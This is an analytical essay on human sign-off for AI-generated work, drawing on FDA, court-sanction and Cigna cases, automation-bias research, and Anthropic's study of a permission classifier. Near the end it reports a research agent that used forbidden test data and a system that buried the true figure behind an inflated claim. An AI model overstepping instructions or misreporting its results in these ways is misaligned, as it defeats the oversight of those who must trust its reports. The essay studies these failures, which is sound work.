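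In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA described its findings in a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). The inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves in the factory. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed the batch records first. The firm had also relied on its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that the tests were reliable, so its reliance was not well founded in the Commission's terms.

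Purolea had used AI agents to help it comply with the law. The agents wrote its product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. The quality unit should have approved these documents, but FDA found that the firm had not reviewed them for accuracy and compliance, which was itself a violation.

The inspectors also told the owner that Purolea should have validated its manufacturing process before distributing any drugs. The owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told her. FDA cited this as an example of overreliance on AI.

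Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA sent the letter. If it starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent. FDA did not object to the firm using agents to write the documents.

The AI was only part of the problem, because even the best procedures would not have kept the leaves out of a factory whose loading door opened straight onto the production area. FDA also doesn't report what the owner asked the agent. A current model would probably mention process validation if asked what a drug manufacturer must do before selling a product, but perhaps not if asked only to write a cleaning procedure.

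The demand for human clearance would catch errors in the documents if the reviewer knew the subject, but it would do less to catch a missing requirement. If the owner had read the agents' documents carefully, she could have corrected a wrong temperature or an impossible mixing time, but she still would not have known that process validation was missing. A QP's training and experience would make them much less likely to miss such a requirement. FDA told Purolea that it should hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation, which would bring in some of the knowledge that neither the owner nor the agents had supplied.

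## Lawyers' signatures on court filings written with AI

Court filings are probably the largest available test of licensed signatures on AI-written work. Lawyers must sign what they file, most filings are public, and opponents have good reason to look for mistakes. When a lawyer cites a case that an AI system invented, the judge often writes a decision explaining who signed the brief, what they had checked and what the penalty is. Most of these lawyers seem to have used chatbots rather than agents, but their position was much like that of someone who has to sign an agent's finished report.

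### What a lawyer certifies under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every motion and brief in a civil case in American federal court. Whoever files the paper certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances."

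A sincere belief that the cases are real therefore doesn't satisfy the rule if the lawyer never checked. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how much time the lawyer had, but a federal appeals court said in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that they exist and are valid. The legal data company Vaquill quotes the ruling in *Oregon AI Sanction*.

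The rule doesn't restrict who writes the draft, so a lawyer can sign a brief that a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote, as long as the lawyer checks it before filing. An engineer who first saw a design after it was finished would probably not have responsible charge of it. But the lawyer has to read every case the brief cites, whereas an auditor could examine a sample.

A judge who finds a violation can fine the lawyer, order them to pay the other side's legal fees, or impose a non-financial sanction such as a training course. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. The rule limits the sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position from similar violations. Judges can also refer the lawyer to the state's disciplinary authorities, which puts the lawyer's licence at risk.

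The rule also contains a safe harbour. An opponent who wants sanctions must first send the motion to the lawyer and wait 21 days, during which the lawyer can withdraw the faulty filing. This spares courts from disputes over honest mistakes, but it also lets a lawyer who checks nothing wait to see whether anybody complains. Judges can act on their own without waiting, though some then require bad faith. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes removing both the safe harbour and the bad-faith requirement when AI has invented the citations.

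### From Mata to 2,334 decisions

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and Peter LoDuca signed the resulting brief. ChatGPT had invented several of the cases it cited, and when Schwartz asked whether one of them was real, it said yes. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper, but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" and that Schwartz and LoDuca had abandoned it. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements after the court questioned the cases, and fined them and their firm $5,000.

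Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has tracked court decisions from around the world since 2025 in his list *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up, usually fake citations. It also includes some decisions in which the court never confirmed the use of AI. The list had reached 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

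Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Lawyer cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by early October. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives a nearly identical figure of 208 for 2025. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 465 lawyer cases.

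It may not continue, because the total for all filers has been falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and only 117 in the fourth by 23 November. These figures don't separate lawyers from other people, and the lawyer cases may not have fallen as much. Langham counted 256 lawyer cases for 2026 as of 27 July, or 1.2 a day. Vaquill's later count is 105 higher, or 1.4 a day since then. This is weak evidence, because Charlotin may have added some older decisions late.

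The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer cases (about 20%) and a payment in 158. The median payment was $3,000, though this mixes fines with awards of legal fees. Many judges only give a warning. Others impose unusual penalties. In January 2026, one judge ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 and speak to bar associations or law students about the experience.

### Which lawyers get caught

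In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) examined 114 American cases from the database that involved lawyers, dated June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices responsible, half were solo practices and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool is known in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

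Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of the list even if every lawyer were equally likely to make the mistake. These figures therefore don't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. But small firms do have less help. A large firm can ask a junior lawyer to look up every citation before filing, while a solo lawyer with a full caseload has to find time to do it.

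Five lawyers appeared in more than one of the cases, and one had four within 30 days.

### The Oregon winery case

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* was a family dispute over a winery. Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers, seeking $12 million according to the ABA Journal. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, practised in California and represented her for free. To appear in Oregon's federal court, he needed a local lawyer to join him, and Timothy Murphy agreed.

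In January 2025, the plaintiffs filed a motion that cited two nonexistent cases. Their next brief, on 4 April, cited seven more. That same day, the brothers' lawyers pointed out the first two and suggested that AI had invented them. Four weeks later, the plaintiffs' third brief cited another six, along with made-up quotations. Brigandi then filed amended versions that removed the fake cases and quotations but kept the statements of law they had been used to support. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted coverup.

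In December 2025, Clarke dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently and fined Brigandi $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each of eight fake quotations:

15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

Clarke took these amounts from an Oregon state court, but worried that lawyers, who "weigh risks and rewards for a living," might decide that the time saved was worth the price. So he also awarded the brothers their legal fees for dealing with the briefs, and in March 2026 he set those fees at $94,704.38. The total came to $110,204.38, the largest penalty against American lawyers in Charlotin's database.

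Brigandi may not have used AI at all. Clarke thought Couvrette had probably used it to draft the briefs herself, and Brigandi later told the court that he had never used it. Either way, he was responsible for checking what he filed. Rule 11 forbids fining clients for bad legal arguments if they have a lawyer, so Clarke could not fine Couvrette, who lost her case instead.

Murphy had signed the application for Brigandi to appear in the case, but not the briefs. He had also attested that he understood the duties of local counsel, who must "meaningfully participate". By his own account, he gave the first motion a cursory review three days after it was filed and did not review the later briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026) quotes Clarke's reasoning that local counsel need not ordinarily check the other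 lawyer's citations but must provide more than a bar number and a signature on the application. Murphy had to pay 15% of the brothers' fees, or $14,205.66.

So Murphy was penalised for breaking a promise about his own role, not for vouching for the citations. An engineer commits a similar offence by sealing a sound design without being in responsible charge of it.

Other courts have been more lenient with lawyers who sign filings that someone else drafted. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, where eight of the nine cases cited in a filing did not exist, a Wyoming judge fined the lawyer who drafted it $3,000 and two others who signed it $1,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which local counsel received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that local counsel had broken the rules of professional conduct but did not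 fine him, after he took responsibility for the errors. His candour deserves some credit, but a lawyer who receives a brief too late to check it has good reason not to sign it.

### What happens when lawyers hide the mistake

In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the federal appeals court for the western states fined the lawyers $2,500 each and imposed a six-month suspension from practice before the court. It attributed the severity to a "repeated failure of candor" and said a lighter penalty might have been enough if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct the filing. The judges added that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", so it generally doesn't matter whether an AI tool or a person made up a cited case.

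Government lawyers have faced sanctions too. The judge in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) found that a federal prosecutor had used AI to draft a brief, failed to verify it, and then lacked candor with the court. This conduct would ordinarily have justified serious sanctions, but the judge issued only a public reprimand because the prosecutor had already suffered professionally.

Courts often reduce penalties for lawyers who explain themselves. In March 2026, an Oregon lawyer faced at least $16,500 in penalties for fake citations and quotations under the state court's schedule. The court ordered him to pay $10,000, partly because he had given a detailed explanation and adopted new office procedures.

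Rewarding candour is reasonable because a quick confession saves everyone else a lot of work. But it also reduces L, the signer's possible loss in the checking inequality, for a lawyer who never checks and plans to apologise if caught. Courts that want both confessions and careful checking would need to impose a substantial penalty even on lawyers who confess at once.

### Did the sanctions deter anyone?

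A signature can deter bad work by giving the signer a reason to check it first. It can also make the work traceable, so that people who find an error know whom to hold responsible. The court cases are much better evidence of traceability than of deterrence.

Deterrence seems at first sight to have failed. Lawyers know how to check whether a case exists, the check takes a few minutes, and the penalties are personal and well publicised. Yet the number of cases involving lawyers rose every year, and Rodriguez concludes that the sanctions have not deterred them. Some judges agree. *The AI Sanction Wave* (ComplexDiscovery, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen bad citations, because smaller fines had proved inadequate. The court did not say whether AI was to blame for the citations.

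Lawyers who have made this mistake can repeat it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who cited an invented precedent, promised that it would not happen again, and then cited another. The state's supreme court sanctioned him.

But the number of cases depends on more than how carefully lawyers check. Roughly,

N = F × e × d

where N is the number of cases in the database, F is the number of filings that lawyers write with AI, e is the share of those that go to court with a fake citation in them, and d is the chance that a judge finds out and writes about it. Deterrence should reduce e, but the database gives only N.

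Between 2024 and 2025, N rose about 15-fold. If F rose fivefold and d threefold, e did not change, but if F rose tenfold and d still rose threefold, e fell by half and the sanctions may have worked well. We can't tell which is closer to the truth without a count of the clean filings.

F has surely grown. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites another in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of lawyers using AI could have grown 15-fold to 54% only if it had been below 4% the year before, which seems unlikely. But counting users doesn't measure how much each one uses AI. A lawyer who went from polishing one letter with AI to drafting every brief with it would count as one user in both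 years.

Detection has probably also improved. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes judges who criticised lawyers for failing to notice fake cases in their opponents' briefs. One California court declined to award legal fees to the winning side, which had not reported the fakes. The decision gives lawyers a financial reason to look up each other's citations.

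People who represent themselves are a useful comparison because they also have to sign their filings but have no licence to lose. By Langham's count, they had 31% more American cases by late July 2026 than in all of 2025, and lawyers had 23% more. The similar growth suggests that wider use of AI and better detection drove much of the increase in both groups. Lawyers probably make fewer of these mistakes per filing, since they file far more papers. Their licences may be part of the reason, but so may their training and access to legal databases.

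The recent fall in cases is not good evidence for deterrence either. Charlotin attributes it mostly to better AI tools, which would reduce fake citations even if lawyers checked nothing.

The checking inequality suggests why fines alone might not do much. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs three minutes to confirm that each one exists. The check costs $300. If there is a 10% chance that the brief contains a fake and a 50% chance that somebody traces it to the lawyer, checking pays when the lawyer would lose more than

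$300 ÷ (0.10 × 0.50) = $6,000

The median payment of $3,000 is only half of that, but for most lawyers the embarrassment, lost clients and risk of a disciplinary case should easily make up the difference, so a lawyer who knew these odds would check.

Pfefferkorn found that in many of the cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could produce inaccurate results. A lawyer who believes there is no chance of a fake has no reason to fear a fine, however large. Better information might therefore have helped more than bigger penalties, at least in the early cases. Ignorance of the risk doesn't explain the third brief in the Oregon case, which came four weeks after the other side had pointed out the fakes. Automation bias may have contributed there and in Alabama.

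I think sanctions probably deterred some lawyers, but many still did not check their filings. The data are also consistent with almost no deterrence. A better test would take random filings from before and after a large local sanction, check every citation, and compare the change with that in a similar court elsewhere. This need not be very expensive, because the non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks's article appeared, already builds free tools for checking AI's legal work against court records.

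### Finding someone to answer for the filing

The evidence for traceability is much stronger. In 466 of the 587 lawyer cases that Vaquill counted, the database lists the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". The courts could question and punish the lawyers without knowing which program had made up the citations or who had typed the prompt. In the Oregon case, this also gave the people harmed somebody to collect from.

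Fines can be hard to collect. In June 2026, Brigandi had still not paid the $15,500 fine, and Clarke ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. The plaintiffs appealed the following month.

Traceability also helps only after someone notices the error. The ABA Journal describes a California dispute over custody of a dog in which one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer then cited them in a proposed court order, and the trial judge adopted the order. Any of the three could have found the error in minutes by looking up the cases.

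This happened in a system where each side can gain by finding the other's mistakes. A client who commissions a feasibility report from an AI agent has no opposing lawyer to check it, so an error could stay in the signed report for years.

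## Why signers stop checking

Rubber-stamping means approving work without doing the check that the approval implies. Jeffrey Stephan did this at GMAC when he signed affidavits without opening the loan files. A notary who does not read a deed is not rubber-stamping, and neither is a QP who relies on a validated process, because their signatures do not imply that they checked those things themselves.

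Stephan could have checked any one of those files. Signers like him can check but don't, usually for some mixture of five reasons: volume, time targets, rare errors, weak traceability and automation bias. The first four fit into the checking inequality, in which a signer checks when q × p × L > c.

Volume and time targets raise c, what the signer gives up by checking. A signer with ten documents a day can spend an hour on a doubtful one, but a signer with 400 would have to neglect dozens of others to do the same. If a manager also punishes slow work, a signer who checks carefully can lose a bonus or even the job. When errors are rare, q is low and most checks find nothing. When traceability is weak, p is low because nobody connects the error with the person who approved it. Automation bias is different because it can lead people to miss a machine's errors even when checking is well worth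 the effort.

### Cigna's denials in bulk

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing these rejections without opening the patients' files.

Cigna's doctors denied claims through a system called PXDX, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed the illnesses for which it would pay for each test or procedure. Software compared each claim's procedure code with its diagnosis code. If they didn't match, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. The medical director then denied claims in batches with an electronic signature. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

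According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. A month of 160 working hours has 576,000 seconds, so she had at most

576,000 ÷ 60,000 = 9.6 seconds

for each claim, if she did nothing else. At the average of 1.2 seconds, all 60,000 would have taken her 20 hours.

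One of her denials went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who had claimed $350 for a blood test. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna wrote to him that the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided that it was justified, and Cigna paid.

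PXDX made financial sense because an ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests themselves. Before PXDX, Cigna had often simply paid the claims. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead it to deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, so an ordinary review of each one would have cost more than it saved.

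Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial, so a doctor who signed a wrong one was unlikely to hear about it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that if medical directors were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output, they would have difficulty complying with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible in each case.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a later rebuttal, Cigna said that the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it examined and that the process covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, patients had already received their treatment, doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and providers in its network should not bill patients for what it refused to pay. Cigna also said that PXDX only matched codes, without algorithms or AI, that the savings went to its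 clients, and that its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims.

Much of the rebuttal reasonably answers anyone who thought that PXDX stopped people from getting care, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the signatures. The 94% were claims that Cigna paid, which no doctor had to review, and the rebuttal doesn't dispute the 1.2 seconds. Matching codes may be a sensible way to handle a $350 test, since software can apply a fixed list as well as a doctor can. But then Cigna could have told patients that the codes didn't match. A letter signed by a doctor, saying that a test was not medically necessary, implies that the doctor considered whether it was.

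### The inquiries and the lawsuit

In May 2023, ProPublica reported that a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents, several state regulators wanted to look more closely at its practices, and two organisations that accredit health insurers had opened investigations. A year later, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that the committee's chair was still monitoring the matter and the Labor Department was still examining such practices. In November 2025, two members of Congress cited the Cigna story in a letter about claim denials to the Labor Department's benefits agency (Scott and DeSaulnier, 2025). None of these inquiries seems to have led to a published finding against the company.

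Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans said that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the PXDX software. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan's plain language did not mean an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button." He also doubted that doctors could oversee the software in 1.2 seconds per claim.

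Drozd had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, but allowed them to amend those claims, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients could not sue over PXDX because Cigna produced evidence that the system had never handled their claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that, more generally, patients in such lawsuits may struggle to prove that an algorithm was involved.

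In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed that August removed another patient from the case, leaving two. Later that month, the two sides reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They were coordinating witness interviews with a second class action over PXDX in Connecticut. The court had set the California trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

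### Four minutes a case

Cigna's medical directors also reviewed more serious requests, one at a time. Debby Day did this for more than 15 years. Nurses prepared the files and recommended whether to pay, and Day decided the cases they wanted to deny or were unsure about. Rucker and Armstrong report that she often found mistakes. One nurse recommended against paying for an ultrasound of a patient's neck, but the patient had injured a hip. In another case, Cigna had refused to pay for a test because it was unnecessary for a sexually transmitted disease, but Day worked out that the patient had toenail fungus.

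Catching these mistakes took time, and Cigna tracked how many cases each doctor handled in a monthly spreadsheet that it shared with more than 70 doctors. The early 2022 versions listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance and gave each doctor a score. The reporters reproduced 87% of the scores exactly by multiplying the number of cases of each type by the minutes listed for that type, adding the results, and dividing by the time the doctor had worked.

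A doctor who spends 140 hours in a month on requests allotted four minutes each must finish 2,100 of them to score 100%. If she takes eight minutes on each, she finishes 1,050 and scores 50%. In October 2020, Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk being fired. By this formula, she could have spent an average of at most 5.7 minutes on each four-minute request.

Doctors earned the same credit whether they corrected a nurse's mistake or repeated it, but repeating it was faster. Day, who retired in 2022, and another former medical director said that colleagues called pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on "click and close". Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but she said nobody would tell her.

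Cigna disputes most of this. It called Day a disgruntled former employee, said it did not let doctors rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, and denied that the score measured speed. It also said the four minutes was the average time its doctors took, while Day understood it as a limit. But an average can easily become a target when a company shows doctors how they compare with their colleagues. Day's supervisor had told her in an email that case volume was one factor in raises and bonuses, which Cigna denies.

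### How a better agent can end checking

A signer can stop checking because the work has improved, even without pressure from a manager. In the earlier example, an agent's design had a 5% chance (q) of containing a catchable error. Signing it unread carried an expected loss of $5,000 and checking it cost $4,000, so the signer checked.

Now suppose a new version of the agent cuts q from 5% to 1% and nothing else changes. The expected loss becomes

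0.01 × 0.20 × $500,000 = $1,000

which is well below $4,000, so the signer stops checking. The table shows what happens over 1,000 designs.

| | Older agent (q = 5%) | Better agent (q = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Designs with an error that a check would catch | 50 | 10 |
| Expected loss from signing one design unread | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Does the signer check? | Yes | No |
| Cost of all the checks | $4 million | Nothing |
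| Catchable errors that reach the client | 0 | 10 |

The agent makes a fifth as many errors, but more of them reach the client. Signers save $4 million on checks and expect to lose $1 million in penalties, for a net gain of $3 million. The clients and their neighbours bear the harm from ten bad designs. If each design brought down a wall and cost them $10 million, the total would be $100 million. Most errors are much less serious, but the checks would still be worth their cost if the average error did more than $400,000 of harm.

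With these numbers, the signer stops checking once q falls below

c ÷ (p × L) = $4,000 ÷ $100,000 = 4%

If an error does $10 million of harm, everyone else would want the checks to continue until q fell below

$4,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.04%

The signer will therefore trust an agent with an error rate between 0.04% and 4%, even though that rate is too high for the people who depend on the signature. An agent might spend several years in that range while it improves. A penalty that works now could be too small for the next model. To keep the signer checking at q = 1%, L would have to rise from $500,000 to more than $2 million, or p from 20% to more than 80%.

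If nobody was checking the older agent, the better one is still an improvement, because the number of errors that reach clients falls from 50 to 10. The loss comes only where people used to check well and then stopped, so it probably matters most in professions where careful checking is the habit.

A better agent could also make checks cheaper, for example by linking each figure in a report to its source. If c fell below $1,000, the signer in the example would start checking again. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations of an AI's output reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. In other studies, explanations increased over-reliance, perhaps because people took a good explanation as a reason not to check.

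Rare errors can also mislead signers about the risk. A signer who carefully checks 100 designs from the older agent has a 0.6% chance of finding no errors (0.95^100). With the better agent, the chance is 37% (0.99^100), and some of the signers who find nothing would reasonably begin to doubt that checking is worthwhile.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on why signers stop checking, by comparing human reviewers with an automated classifier. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission by default before running most commands, so a user might give dozens of small sign-offs in an afternoon. Anthropic has since built the classifier, a separate AI check that blocks risky commands and lets the others run.

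A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people caught only six that it had let through. People also did worse later in a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people rather than following the same people as they tired.

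Ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer might approve 99%, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. They probably read plans more carefully, since there are fewer of them and each affects much more of the work. Plans also give users more to disagree with, and someone might reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

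Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so L was close to zero for them, which could matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker automation bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

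Anthropic also looked at real sessions, in which users did have something to lose. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

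The comparison is also with typical reviewers, who may have been approving prompts without reading them. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that a user who carefully approves every action might be worse off with the classifier, and did not recommend replacing careful human review where the stakes are high. The August figures suggest that few people review that carefully for long.

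### Automation bias in a flight simulator

Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before coding agents existed. They distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's advice even though better evidence contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch several gauges and respond to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that told them when an event occurred and what to do, but the aid did not report six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed an average of 0.18.

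The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. The experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, so they could have caught the errors by checking the gauges. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. It seems that people can doubt a machine when asked about it and still not check its instructions.

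Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the others. The aid helped with most events and did harm only when it failed. A company that measured its reviewers' overall accuracy could see the same improvement and never notice that they had stopped catching the machine's mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. The first result fits the checking inequality, since the extra work raises c. The second is harder to fix with penalties, because people who think well of the AI may not expect to find many mistakes.

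### Does accountability help?

If automation bias comes partly from a lack of care, making people answer for their work should reduce it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a similar flying task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation bias errors. This gives some reason to hope that a signature will make reviewers more careful.

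Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards, so it does not show that feeling accountable caused them to check more. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

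One plausible explanation is that professional pilots already had so much reason to be careful that an experimenter could give them little more. The evidence on naming audit partners suggests something similar. In the laboratory study of auditors, signing helped mainly people who already cared about social norms.

A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students an aid for telling friends from enemies in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable. This suggests that accountability can offset the effect of an unreliable aid. It is weaker evidence about an agent that is right 99% of the time, whose work signers have the least reason to check.

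Recent research on AI advice has studied incentives, which are related to accountability but distinct from it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because of how the work rewards them, and compares several ways to change those rewards. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. This is worrying for sign-off, because a reviewer who is unsure about an agent's work should say so and withhold the signature.

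Neither of these studies tests what happens when a named person must later justify approving a language model's work. The older experiments come closer, but they involved gauges and targets rather than long reports, and participants worked for a session or two rather than for years. In them, accountability helped when people had to answer for their accuracy or for the overall result. It did not measurably help professionals when an experimenter imposed it, though those who felt accountable regardless did better.

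A signature makes people accountable for being right only if somebody later finds out whether they were. Day says that Cigna's doctors had to answer every month for how many cases they closed, but that she could not find out how many of those decisions Cigna later reversed.

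## Signing for work that the signer cannot check

Cigna's medical directors could have opened the files, but other signers cannot check an agent's work even with plenty of time and the intention to be careful, because there is too much of it, they lack the expertise, or the agent left no usable record of what it did. These obstacles often occur together but have different remedies.

When the only obstacle to checking work is that there is too much of it, money can usually solve the problem. If a feasibility report cites 600 sources and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes 100 hours. Any competent reader could check any one of the sources, so the client can hire more readers or settle for a random sample.

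Extra hours help much less if the signer lacks the expertise. A structural engineer could study a model of groundwater contamination for a month and never notice that it uses the wrong decay rate. North Carolina's rule that engineers must be able to reproduce AI output is meant to exclude such signers. But expertise is only a partial defence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

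Without adequate records, even an expert with unlimited time may be unable to check an agent's work. If an agent reports that its model did well on unseen test data, someone who has only the report can't tell whether this is true. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe how their research agent downloaded the test data for a protein-prediction task, despite instructions to avoid it. They found out because the system saves a record of every step. They then restored an earlier version of the project and reran the later work under tighter controls.

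Queen and colleagues also measured how much the records help an auditor. They took 50 of their agent's claims about its research, corrupted 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the corrupted ones. They scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of corrupted claims it flagged with the share of flagged claims that were actually corrupted, and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record but 0.268 with only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667.

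Even when a record exists, it can be hard to use. Kosmos, another AI research system, put the true figure behind one inflated claim in a separate output that the summary only referred to, and three of six auditors missed it. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* want decision traces, which include an agent's reasoning steps and tool use, because ordinary logs contain only inputs and outputs. In the accompanying survey of 370 executives, 76.1% rated transparent audit trails critical or highly critical. The survey comes from Credo AI, which sells governance software, but the demand for audit trails is plausible.

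### Sorting work by the cost of checking

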